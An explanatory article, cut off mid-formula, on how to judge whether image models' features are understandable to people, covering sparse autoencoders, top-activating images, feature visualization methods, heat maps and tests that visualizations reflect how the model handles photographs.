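# How to judge whether an image model's learned representation is understandable to people

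## What is being judged and what "understandable" can mean

An image model is a neural network that takes a picture and computes something from it, such as the name of the object in view, an outline of each object, or a list of numbers for another program to use. It learns its rules through training, which adjusts millions of internal weights until the outputs are good, and the numbers it computes on the way to an output have no labels. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, often report that some of these numbers stand for things people recognise, such as stripes, wheels or dog faces. Their evidence is usually a small set of pictures. How much anyone can conclude from the pictures depends on what the researcher is judging (one number, a combination of numbers, or a whole stage of the computation) and on what "understandable" means. People in the field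 use that word in at least five ways.

### From pixels to activations

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, enters the model as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The model processes these numbers through a series of layers, each computing a new set of numbers from the previous set, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers computed between the input and the output are called activations. The model's representation of an image is the full set of activations for that image, at one layer or several.

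A unit is a single neuron or channel of the network as its designers built it, and what it computes is a weighted sum. For the common kinds of layer, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, write it as

$$a_u = W_u \cdot q + b_u$$

where $q$ holds the activations of the preceding layer, $W_u$ holds one weight for each of them, and $b_u$ is a constant. A simple nonlinear function usually follows. The popular ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone; without some such step, the whole stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum.

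The network applies the same weights at many places in the picture, so each unit has many activations per image. Convolutional networks, the standard design until about 2020, slide each unit across the image to get a grid of values. Vision transformers, the design behind most current image models, cut the picture into square patches, compute a list of activations for each patch, and mix information between patches from layer to layer. Cutting the photograph into patches 16 pixels wide gives 196 of them, and a mid-sized transformer keeps 768 values for each. Even a late layer therefore holds 150,528 numbers, as many as the photograph, but they represent different things. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) found that in AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, units for colours and textures dominated the early layers, while more units for objects and their parts appeared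 in the last convolutional layer.

### Units, directions and features

A feature is whatever someone sets out to interpret. The obvious candidate is a unit, and some units are easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues, for instance, open with an object classifier in which one unit detects bicycle wheels. Many others are harder. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. AISafety.info's explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard example, a neuron that activates strongly for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, though nobody has found a property that cats and cars share.

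A unit can easily come to respond to unrelated things because its activation depends on a weighted sum of earlier units' values. Bağcı and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Suppose, for illustration, that it puts a weight of 2 on an earlier unit for snouts and a weight of 2 on another for varnished wood. A dog that gives the snout unit a value of 3 and a violin that gives the wood unit a value of 3 each produce an activation of 6, so the activation alone doesn't show which one caused it. That information is still available one layer back, and *DUNE* uses it by sorting a unit's strongest responses according to which earlier units contributed to them, then splitting the unit into one sub-unit per group.

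The usual explanation for why training produces such units is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 768 values per patch has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if the model uses several thousand features, their directions must overlap. The overlap causes few errors when features are rare. The paper gives an example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along each of the others gives −½. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so all three values are correct. When all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the layer holds the same values as for an image containing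 none of them. The scheme works as long as that seldom happens, but the two units have to represent three features between them.

A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has two features and two units, so there is enough room, and the features are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the units. A picture with only stripes, at strength 1, gives both units an activation of 0.71. A picture with only a wheel gives them 0.71 and −0.71. Both units respond to both features, but no information is lost. Multiplying each activation by 0.71 and adding the results gives 1 for the stripes and 0 for the wheel. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinates in which one looks. They also point out that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

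A direction in a layer is a list of coefficients, one per unit. Multiplying each unit's activation by its coefficient and adding the results gives how far an image's activations extend along that direction. A single unit is the special case where its own coefficient is 1 and all the others are 0.

The evidence is mixed on whether units are more understandable than other directions. When Bau and colleagues replaced the units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with randomly rotated directions, the number of human concepts they could match to single directions fell by 80%, although a network that undoes the rotation classifies exactly as before. This suggests that training had aligned some concepts with units. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the directions along which AlexNet's activations vary most are easier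 for people to understand than its neurons and better reflect what the network does. In language models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that certain neurons are as sparse a set of features as the learned directions meant to replace them. It is safest to treat "units are unreadable" as a common finding with exceptions, and to name the unit or direction in any claim about it.

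### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

A layer has infinitely many directions, and somebody has to choose. The most common tool at present is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give its two halves for the activations $e$ of a single image patch. The encoder is

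$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

and the decoder is

$$\hat{e} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The encoder first subtracts $b_{pre}$, a typical set of activations (usually a kind of median over the training images), which leaves what is unusual about this patch. It then multiplies the result by $W_{enc}$, which has one row per feature. Each row is a direction, and multiplying by it gives that feature a score. Adding $b_{enc}$ shifts the scores up or down, which in effect gives each feature its own threshold. Finally, $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero, either with a ReLU or by keeping only the highest few. The result is $z$, the list of feature activations.

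The decoder reconstructs $e$ from $z$. Each column $d_k$ of $W_{dec}$ is a direction belonging to one feature, and the reconstruction $\hat{e}$ is the typical activation plus the sum of $z_k d_k$ over the active features. An SAE feature thus has an encoder row that determines when it is active and a decoder column that determines what it adds to $\hat{e}$. These two directions can differ. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make $\hat{e}$ close to $e$ while keeping $z$ mostly zero.

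*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) turned the 768 values per patch of several vision transformers into dictionaries of 7,680 features and kept the 38 highest for each patch. This gives a researcher ten times as many candidates to examine, each inactive on almost all patches. The hope is that each feature now stands for a single thing.

It is only a hope, because nothing in the training objective refers to people. Chiaburu and colleagues list what SAE designers do aim for (more features than dimensions, few of them active at once, directions nearly perpendicular) and argue that these conditions may be necessary for features that people understand but don't guarantee them. The reconstruction is also imperfect. In the six models that Colin and colleagues studied, it accounted for 71% to 90% of the variation in the activations, and no feature in the dictionary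 covers the rest. They then trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start. Depending on the model, 50% to 84% of the original features had a reasonably close counterpart in the new dictionary. The features an SAE finds therefore depend on the particular training run as well as on the model.

### Five criteria for "understandable"

No definition of "understandable" settles the matter in advance. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) makes the point that philosophers have failed to find necessary and sufficient conditions even for many everyday categories, and proposes to measure people's judgments instead. Researchers have done so in different ways, which come down to five tests:

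- Naming: a viewer who has studied a feature's pictures can put into words what it responds to.
- Prediction: a viewer can tell which new image will activate the feature, or where in a new image it will be active.
- Matching a label: the feature is active on the images that people have labelled with some attribute, such as "striped belly", and inactive on the others.
- Stability across layers: a concept that somebody finds in one layer still picks out the same thing in the next.
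- Shared sameness: two images to which the model gives the same activations look the same to people.

Bau and colleagues scored every unit against a large stock of labelled concepts, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does the same for SAE features. Borowski and colleagues (2021) introduced a test of prediction in which people choose between two images, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran it on nine models. Colin and colleagues instead asked viewers to click where a feature is active, which tests the "where" half of prediction, or to describe the feature in a sentence, which tests naming.

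These tests assess different things. Naming, prediction and label matching assess one feature at a time. Stability tests follow a concept through several layers, often using a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in one layer that separates images showing the concept from images that don't. The shared sameness test doesn't use features. The researcher optimises an image until its activations at a chosen layer match those of a reference photograph, then asks whether a person would take the result, called a metamer, for the same thing. A layer with a perfect stripe feature could still fail this test if the model treats images as the same when they differ in a way that people notice but the stripe feature doesn't track.

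Different criteria can give different results even for a single feature. The automatic matching of Bau and colleagues labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk", while a person labelled it "horizontal lines", and both labels fit the pictures. They also concede that a unit for a familiar concept scores badly if the concept is missing from the label set. Colin and colleagues go further, objecting that label matching conflates agreement with a vocabulary and being understandable. In their terms, a feature may be active in a predictable place but hard to describe, or easy to name but hard to point to. Klotz and colleagues defend label matching on practical grounds, since human labels record what observers consistently pick out and can be applied to thousands of features without a new study of viewers each time. That seems a fair reason to trust a high matching score, but a weak reason to conclude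 anything from a low one.

Some features may fail every test of whether people can understand them and still play a role in the model's computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information and treats being interpretable to people as a property that only some concepts have. On this view, a feature that nobody can name may be a regularity in images that people have no word for, and it is not a sign of a fault in the model or the SAE.

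### Three claims about feature S

Take an invented case. A model names bird species from photographs, and a researcher has trained an SAE with 7,680 features on one of its late layers. One of these, feature S, is active on 620 of 10,000 test photographs. The researcher pulls up its nine top-activating images, the nine that give S its highest activations, and all nine show a bird with a striped belly. (S and all its figures, here and later, are invented.) Three different claims are now within easy reach:

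- The picture is clear: anyone who looks at the nine images sees striped bellies.
- The description is true: S is active when a photograph shows a striped belly, and otherwise not.
- The model is understood: the researcher knows how the model uses striped bellies to decide, say, that a bird is a pine siskin, a small finch with streaked underparts.

The three are easy to confuse because the same nine images seem to support all of them. A clear picture can still lead to a false description. The nine images are the 1.5% with the most extreme values among the photographs on which S is active. The other 611 may show striped wings, reeds or garden fences, in which case S responds to stripes, and the nine show bellies only because of how they were chosen. Alternatively, S may respond to the streambank where the striped species in this collection happen to perch.

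The description may also claim too much in the other direction. An SAE can split "striped belly", an example from Klotz and colleagues, into one feature for stripes and one for bellies, so that neither alone matches the label well. A feature can also have gaps. Shi and colleagues describe how a general feature can be inactive on exactly those inputs where a more specific one is active, while its top-activating examples still look consistent. If the SAE also has a feature for striped sparrows, S might be inactive on all of them, and the nine images would not reveal this.

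Experiments show that people go wrong at this step. In the study by Colin and colleagues, viewers who wrote descriptions also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident, averaging 3.68, about the features of DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images. Yet when viewers had to click where a feature would be active in a new image, DINOv2 scored lowest of the six models, with 71 on a scale where 50 is chance. An older kind of model of the same size, trained on labelled images, scored 86 with a confidence of 3.61.

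A 2021 experiment on text gave a more drastic result. As Shi and colleagues recount, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most activated a unit or direction in BERT, a language model of the time. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The patterns were really in the sentences, but they were no evidence that training had given the unit a meaning. One unit even supported three confident and incompatible descriptions, depending on which collection of texts supplied the sentences. In the rotated AlexNet, by contrast, random directions did much worse than units. The models differ, but the AlexNet test was also stricter, because a match with a label has to hold across a whole data set, whereas a pattern among top examples has to hold only among those examples.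 So far, S has passed a test of the less strict kind.

Suppose the description is correct, and S is active only on striped bellies. Researchers may still not understand the model, because people can describe a feature well even if the network doesn't use it. The model might recognise a pine siskin by its thin bill and the yellow in its wing, without using S, in which case setting S to zero would leave the answer unchanged. Even if the answer did change, S is only one of 7,680 features in one layer, and the researcher would still have to find out what the later layers do with it and what else affects the decision.

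An exact description is also not enough for understanding. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* observes that people know the arithmetic of every neuron in a neural network but still cannot explain why it results in the behaviour they see. The formula given above for a unit is exact for any bird photograph, but it does not help someone understand why the model mistook a siskin for a sparrow.

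Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, which is a useful way to see how far apart the claims are. At the lowest level, the activations contain some trace of the feature. At higher levels, researchers have recovered the feature's direction, and then shown that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the proposed mechanism. At the highest level, an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts the effects of changes that weren't used to construct it. For feature S, this would mean correctly predicting, before running the model, its answers when someone paints out the stripes on a siskin it has never processed and when someone paints the same stripes on a goldfinch.

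## Choosing features and making pictures of them

Before anyone looks at feature S, the researcher has made several choices that affect how understandable the layer will seem. They examined SAE features instead of the layer's own units, selected feature S from 7,680 features, and illustrated it with the photographs that activate it most.

### Units or dictionary features

Viewers find learned directions modestly easier to understand than units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments, with 481 participants in the 2026 revision. They took 80 units from each of two older convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, both trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They matched each unit with a direction from a learned dictionary. To find that direction, they collected the 300 images that activate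 the unit most, broke the layer's activations on those images down into ten directions, and kept the one that was most often the strongest.

The dictionary method was not an SAE but non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates the table of activations $A$, with one row per image, as

$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0$$

where $D$ holds the ten directions and $Z$ holds how much of each direction an image contains. Because no entry is negative, every image is a sum of parts. Colin and Goetschalckx's team preferred this to an SAE because activations after a ReLU can't be negative either, whereas an SAE can learn directions that no real activation could follow. Their results therefore support dictionaries in general, and SAEs only by analogy.

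In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activate a feature, nine contrasting images on the left, and two new images in between. The participant then picked the new image that belonged with the images on the right. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with units or all with dictionary directions.

| Experiment | Network | Units | Dictionary directions |
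|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, contrast images from similar categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

For Experiment II, the researchers looked for contrast images from the same ImageNet categories as the right-hand panel, or from neighbouring ones. Without this control, a participant who saw a left panel full of monkeys and a monkey in one of the new images could choose the other image without knowing what the feature responds to. The gap widened from about 5 points to 9, mostly because of units in ResNet50's last stage, but the change between the two experiments wasn't statistically significant. In both experiments, the advantage of dictionary directions was larger in deeper layers.

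The choice of features also affects comparisons between models. ResNet50 and VGG16 scored about the same on units, but ResNet50 scored higher on dictionary directions. Its directions were spread over more units than VGG16's, so testing single units put it at a disadvantage. Ranking models by their units therefore partly measures how well each model's features line up with units.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the margin. First, the partner direction represents the most common theme among a unit's top images. If a unit responds to dogs and violins, its partner may be "dogs", and the test ignores the violins. So the experiments show that a clear direction can be extracted from a unit that mixes themes, but not that the whole dictionary is clear. Second, the dictionary directions may not matter more to the network's output than the units do. The 2024 version reported that they did,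 but the revision finds no significant difference for ResNet50. I would still start with dictionary features in a late layer and keep some units as a comparison.

### Which features to open

A dictionary of 7,680 features makes it easy to find good examples. If only one in a hundred were clear, there would still be about 77, more than enough to fill a paper's figures. A reader who sees twelve striking features can't tell whether most features in the layer look like that or almost none do.

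Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) give an idea of the size of the effect in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They generated pictures for features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and scored them with an automatic measure of image quality. The two features whose scores they report individually got 0.73 and 0.70, while 100 randomly chosen features averaged 0.58.

A random sample of features supports a claim about the whole layer, but it includes many features that hardly affect the output. Researchers who care about the model's decisions may therefore prefer to sample by importance. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured importance by multiplying a feature's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. A feature with an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.5 scores 2, while one with an activation of 10 and a slope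 near zero scores almost nothing. They drew one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and took the three most important features for each, giving 1,677 trials per model. These trials covered between 545 and 1,305 distinct features, because the same feature can matter for several photographs. They also left out features active on more than 10% of patches, a filter worth reporting because widespread features may be among the hardest to interpret.

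With a limited number of answers from viewers, is it better to test many features once or a few features often? Suppose viewers give $m$ answers on each of $n$ features. The variance of the estimated average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_f$ is how much features differ from one another and $\sigma_a$ is how much answers about the same feature differ. The second term depends only on the total number of answers, $nm$. The first shrinks only when $n$ grows. For illustration, take 400 answers, with $\sigma_f = 0.1$ and $\sigma_a = 0.3$. Four hundred features tested once give a standard error of 0.016, and forty features tested ten times give 0.022.

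Colin and Goetschalckx's team reached the same recommendation from a pilot on 80 DINOv2 neurons, whose average score was 0.556. When they repeatedly drew 30 of the neurons and kept all the answers for each, the average varied by 0.014. When they kept all 80 but used only three answers about a single image for each, it varied by 0.028. These figures support the recommendation less strongly than the formula does, because the designs differ in their total number of answers, and the average of 30 neurons drawn from the 80 can't be very far from the average of all 80. Testing more features reduces the error from leaving thousands of neurons untested, but the pilot doesn't measure that error.

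All this applies to averages over a model. A claim about feature S itself is better tested with the opposite design, which collects many answers about S. If the researcher found S by scrolling through the dictionary until something striking turned up, its stripes are evidence only about S.

### Ranking photographs, and looking below the top

A feature has a separate activation for each of a photograph's 196 patches, so ranking whole photographs requires combining those activations into one number. The usual choices are the maximum and the average, which can rank photographs very differently. Suppose a feature's activation is 12 on one patch of a siskin photograph and 3 on sixty patches of a picket fence photograph, with zeros elsewhere. The maximum ranks the siskin first (12 against 3), while the average ranks the fence first (0.92 against 0.06). *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025)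 cuts training images into crops, ranks the crops by average activation, and keeps at most one per image to prevent near-copies from filling the panel.

Whatever the rule, the top nine are extreme cases. In the viewer experiments on ResNet50 and VGG16, the "strongly activating" panel for a unit came from the top 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 0.3%. Zhou and colleagues treat the top of the list as the limit of a weighting scheme in which each image $x_i$ in the collection gets the weight

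$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta s(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s(x_j)}}$$

where $s(x_i)$ is the feature's activation and $\beta$ sets how strongly high activations count. With $\beta = 1$, an image with activation 12 counts about 7 times as much as one with activation 10. With $\beta = 5$ it counts 22,000 times as much, and everything except a few extreme images drops out.

Showing random images above a threshold is only a partial solution. High activations are rare, so many of the images that pass are only just above the threshold, and a small change in it can replace a good part of the panel. The researcher needs a sample from the whole activation range. As Colin and colleagues recount, Bricken and colleagues (2023) took this approach with a language model, having one author rate 162 features from examples across each feature's activation range.

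The researcher divides the 620 photographs that activate feature S into four bands by maximum activation, looks at every photograph in the top band, and draws 20 at random from each of the others. All the numbers are invented.

| Activation of S | Photographs in band | Examined | Striped belly | Other stripes | No stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 61 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
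| 3 to 6 | 175 | 20 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 0 to 3 | 370 | 20 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

The top nine photographs all come from the first row, where "striped belly" seems to describe them very well. In the third row, it fits 6 photographs in 20. The others include barred wings, reeds, a garden fence and some plain brown birds. Scaling each sample up to the size of its band suggests that about 142 of the 620 photographs, or 23%, show striped bellies. About 60% show stripes of any kind.

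Activations below 3 are faint and may be meaningless, so it is reasonable to count them less than strong ones. Weighting each photograph by the midpoint of its band raises the figures to 37% for striped bellies and 73% for stripes. With or without this weighting, "stripes, most strongly on bellies" is a better description than "striped belly". Samples of 20 leave wide margins of error (6 in 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 50%), but the fall from the first row to the third is too steep to be an accident of sampling. The table contains only photographs on which S is active, so finding striped bellies on which S is inactive requires a further sample from the other 9,380.

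### Building a picture by optimisation

Ranking can only return what is in the collection, so it can't separate the stripes from a streambank where all the striped birds perch. Feature visualization avoids this by constructing an image from scratch. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, trace the method to Erhan and colleagues in 2009. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) restates it as a search for the image $x$ that gives a unit its highest activation $a(x)$:

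$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} a(x)$$

No formula gives the answer for a deep network, so the procedure climbs towards it in small steps. It starts from an image of random noise and computes $a(x)$. It then works backwards through the network to find, for every pixel, how much $a$ would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. These 150,528 slopes make up the gradient. The procedure changes each pixel in proportion to its slope and repeats, while the network's weights stay fixed:

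$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

The step size is $\eta$. For a toy unit with two pixels and $a = 2x_1 - x_2$, the slopes are 2 and −1. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), where $a = 0.5$, a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.7, 0.4), where $a = 1$. In a real network, the slopes change after every step and the climb ends at a local peak that depends on the starting noise, so running the climb from several starting points is worthwhile.

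For an SAE feature, $a(x)$ is the feature's value in the list $z$, so the gradient also passes through the encoder. *SALVE* (2025) does this for an image classifier. A feature at zero has zero gradient, and most SAE features are at zero on random noise. A common remedy is to maximise the encoder's score before the step that sets it to zero. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which studies image generators, optimises a raw channel and an SAE feature from the same layer with the same procedure, so any difference in how readable the two pictures are can be attributed to the SAE.

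Without further constraints the result is usually high-frequency noise that strongly activates the feature and means nothing to a viewer. Much of the work since 2009 has gone into preventing this. The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for images that look wrong:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

*SALVE* combines two common penalties. One grows with the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme colours. The other, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle but also stripes. A row of eight pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 7, while a row with a single edge has 1. With a large $\lambda$, the picture of feature S would show broader and softer stripes than the ones the feature responds to best, and a viewer could not tell.

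Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that patterns keep growing only if they don't depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. Olah and colleagues (2017) combined these random changes with describing the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine detail. They optimised the waves instead of the pixels and boosted the broad ones. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method needed at least a dozen kinds of random transformation on VGG and failed on newer networks no matter how many were added. For a vision transformer, the pictures contained far more fine detail than ordinary photographs do.

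Their own method, MACO, fixes the amount of grain in advance. Each wave has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which is where its crests fall. Recognition depends mostly on phase, because the phases determine where edges line up. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and lets the optimisation change only the phases:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

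Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ holds the phases, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. A random crop, covering a quarter of the image on average, and a little added noise are enough. The gradients collected during optimisation also show which areas it worked on, so the rest can be faded out in the final picture.

MACO's pictures depend much less on the network used to make them than the 2017 method's do. When Fel and colleagues made pictures of ImageNet classes from a ResNet and fed them to VGG16, it assigned the intended class to 90% of MACO's pictures and 20% of the 2017 method's. For the vision transformer the gain was smaller, with 50% for MACO and 30% for the 2017 method. In a study, 174 participants also predicted output units better with MACO's pictures than with the older ones.

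Making the pictures look more natural lowers the target's activation. As Fel's team removed the crops and then the noise, activation rose from 5 to 8 and then to nearly 12, while the pictures looked less like natural images. The team acknowledges that an informative picture may sometimes need an unnatural spectrum. Feature S is an example. A regular pattern of fine stripes concentrates its strength in a few waves, and MACO can't produce one because it has to include all the other waves at their average strength.

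### How a prior can supply the natural look

A penalty for unnatural images is equivalent to an assumption about which images are likely. Zhou and colleagues make this explicit: maximising $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ gives the single most probable image under a distribution proportional to

$$e^{a(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

The second factor is the prior, which has nothing to do with the feature. Every readable feature visualization, including MACO's, therefore mixes the feature with a prior, though the prior's contribution varies.

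They add that the most probable image may be nothing like a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but in practice nobody will ever see it. An optimised image can be atypical in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues observe that optimised images also tend to activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. This leaves open whether the network processes them as it would photographs.

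The strongest priors are image generators. One approach searches only among images a trained generator can produce, so the result looks like a photograph for almost any feature. Fel's team rejected this for MACO because nobody can then tell what in the image comes from the generator and what comes from the network under study. Görgün and colleagues make the same objection.

*VITAL* uses real photographs as a reference instead. Görgün's team run reference images through the network, record how each channel's activations are distributed at a few layers, and optimise the new image until its activations have a similar distribution. If a channel is high at 5 of 196 places in the references, the method penalises an image where it is high at 80, which suppresses the repetition typical of older visualisations. They also weight each activation by how much it contributes to the target unit. For example,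 grass may appear in many photographs that activate a beak unit without contributing to that activation, and the weighting keeps the grass out of the new image.

For a unit inside the network, however, the references are the crops that activate it most. A *VITAL* picture of feature S would start from striped bellies, so it would probably show one. The picture would be a useful summary of the top images, but it couldn't independently confirm what they suggest.

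The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, EnergyDPS, does use a generator, with a clear statement of what it is supposed to produce. Among all distributions of images whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they look for the one closest to natural images. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of an image under the generator and $s(x)$ is the feature's activation. The generator is a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image over many small denoising steps. At each step EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, computes how the feature's activation on it would change, and moves the image in the direction that raises it.

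The prior in the formula can mislead viewers. Suppose S responds only to stripes, with an activation of 5 for both a striped bird and a striped fence. Suppose also that the generator learned from bird photographs and produces striped birds nine times as often as striped fences. The factor $e^{\beta s(x)}$ is the same for both, however large $\beta$ is, so it cancels, and nine out of ten pictures show a bird. The viewer wrongly concludes that S responds to birds.

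Four people rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how clearly pictures of a hundred DINOv3 features conveyed a shared concept. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92, with each method tuned to reach a similar activation. That is a large gain, but people would rate the pictures just as clear if the concept came from the generator rather than the feature. Zhou's team concede that a natural-image prior can favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural evidence that the model does use.

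Recent work also suggests that a readable picture doesn't always need an explicit prior. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) describes a method that starts from a real photograph and replaces the gradient. For any one input, a network acts roughly like a single large matrix, and the row of that matrix for a given output is a pattern the size of the image. The method adds this pattern to the photograph, recomputes it, and repeats, typically five times. It also softens the on-off decisions of the ReLUs during the backward pass, so that parts just below the threshold still contribute. With "ostrich" as the target, necks, beaks and eyes appear in photographs that contained no ostrich, whereas ordinary gradients mostly give noise. The starting photograph supplies much of the natural look, and the tests concern output classes, so how well the method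 works for something like S is an open question.

To test any generated picture of S, the researcher can cut out the bird, leave the stripes on a plain background, and measure the activation again. If S stays near its old value, the bird came from the generator's prior. The researcher can also check this by generating a second set of pictures with a generator trained on other photographs, but that is slower.

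### Heat maps

A photograph of a siskin contains a belly, a bill, a branch and some sky, and a high activation doesn't show which of them produced it. Plotting the feature's activation patch by patch is quick, but transformers mix information between patches, so the patch where S is active may not contain what activates it. Masking methods hide parts of the image to test which ones activate the feature. Colin and colleagues used one such method, RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), to show these parts to viewers.

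RISE generates a large number of random masks, each of which darkens some areas and leaves others visible. It multiplies the image by each mask $M_i$, runs the result through the network, and records the activation. The value of the heat map at pixel $p$ is the average activation over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

$$H(p) = \frac{\sum_i a(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(p)}{\sum_i M_i(p)}$$

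In an invented example, an image has four regions, each visible in half of the masks. The belly adds 8 to the activation of S, the branch adds 2, and the bill and the sky add nothing. Averaged over the masks in which the belly is visible, the activation is 9, which is 8 from the belly plus 1 because the branch is visible half of the time. The same calculation gives 6 for the branch and 5 each for the bill and the sky, even though those two contribute nothing. Depending on the colour scale, the branch can look like part of what activates S or like background.

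The colour of the mask matters too. A black patch removes information, but it also creates an image unlike anything in the training data, and its edges might activate a feature for stripes. The choice of replacement also affects the scores that researchers use to compare heat-map methods. Deletion, a common score, replaces the pixels that a map marks as most important and measures how quickly the model's output falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking depended heavily on whether they replaced the pixels with zeros, noise, a mean colour or something else. Even for a purely linear model, RISE is among the best methods when the replacement is zero, but plain gradient methods take its place when the replacement is random noise. None of the usual replacements removed information well while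 keeping the image natural.

Picard and colleagues also warn that a map can make sense to people without reflecting what the model does. A map centred on a bird's belly is convincing partly because a person would look there. Comparing the map with one from a second method that computes importance differently gives some protection. Colin and Goetschalckx's team located the peaks of such maps on the RISE maps and got median scores of 0.89 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Both methods hide parts of the image, though, so they may share some errors.

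In their study, each viewer saw a MACO picture, nine top-activating images and the nine matching heat maps. The heat maps add information about location, but they cover the same nine images, so both sets come from the extreme end of the range. Heat maps are at least as useful lower in the range. For example, six of the 20 photographs with S from 3 to 6 were counted as striped bellies because the bird in them had one. If the heat maps for two of these peaked on the reeds behind the bird, those two would belong under "other stripes", and the share of striped bellies in that band would fall from 30% to 20%.

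## Checking that a synthetic picture reflects how the model handles ordinary images

Cutting the bird out of a generated picture shows whether S's activation depends on the bird, but not whether the network computes that activation the same way it does for a photograph. A synthetic image can activate a feature through earlier units that are inactive on ordinary photographs. Such an image, even a clear one, is a poor guide to how the network processes a photograph of a real siskin.

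Feature visualizations can misrepresent how a model handles ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues altered Inception-V1, a 2014 convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet, so that its feature visualizations showed almost anything they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet photographs only fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. This requires tampering with the model, so the result matters most to an outside auditor inspecting a network that someone else trained. The team then looked for a milder version of the problem in an unaltered network.

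### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues check a finished visualization by feeding it back through the network as if it were a photograph and recording the activations at every layer. For a visualization of the "cat" output unit, they compare these activations with those of cat photographs. They use two other comparisons to judge how similar the activations are. Comparing cat photographs with each other gives a ceiling, because a good visualization can't be expected to resemble cat photographs more than they resemble one another. Comparing cat photographs with photographs of other classes gives a floor. They chose output units because we know what each one should respond to, such as cats for the "cat" unit.

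The measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks a layer's activations from highest to lowest for each of two images and compares the rankings. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

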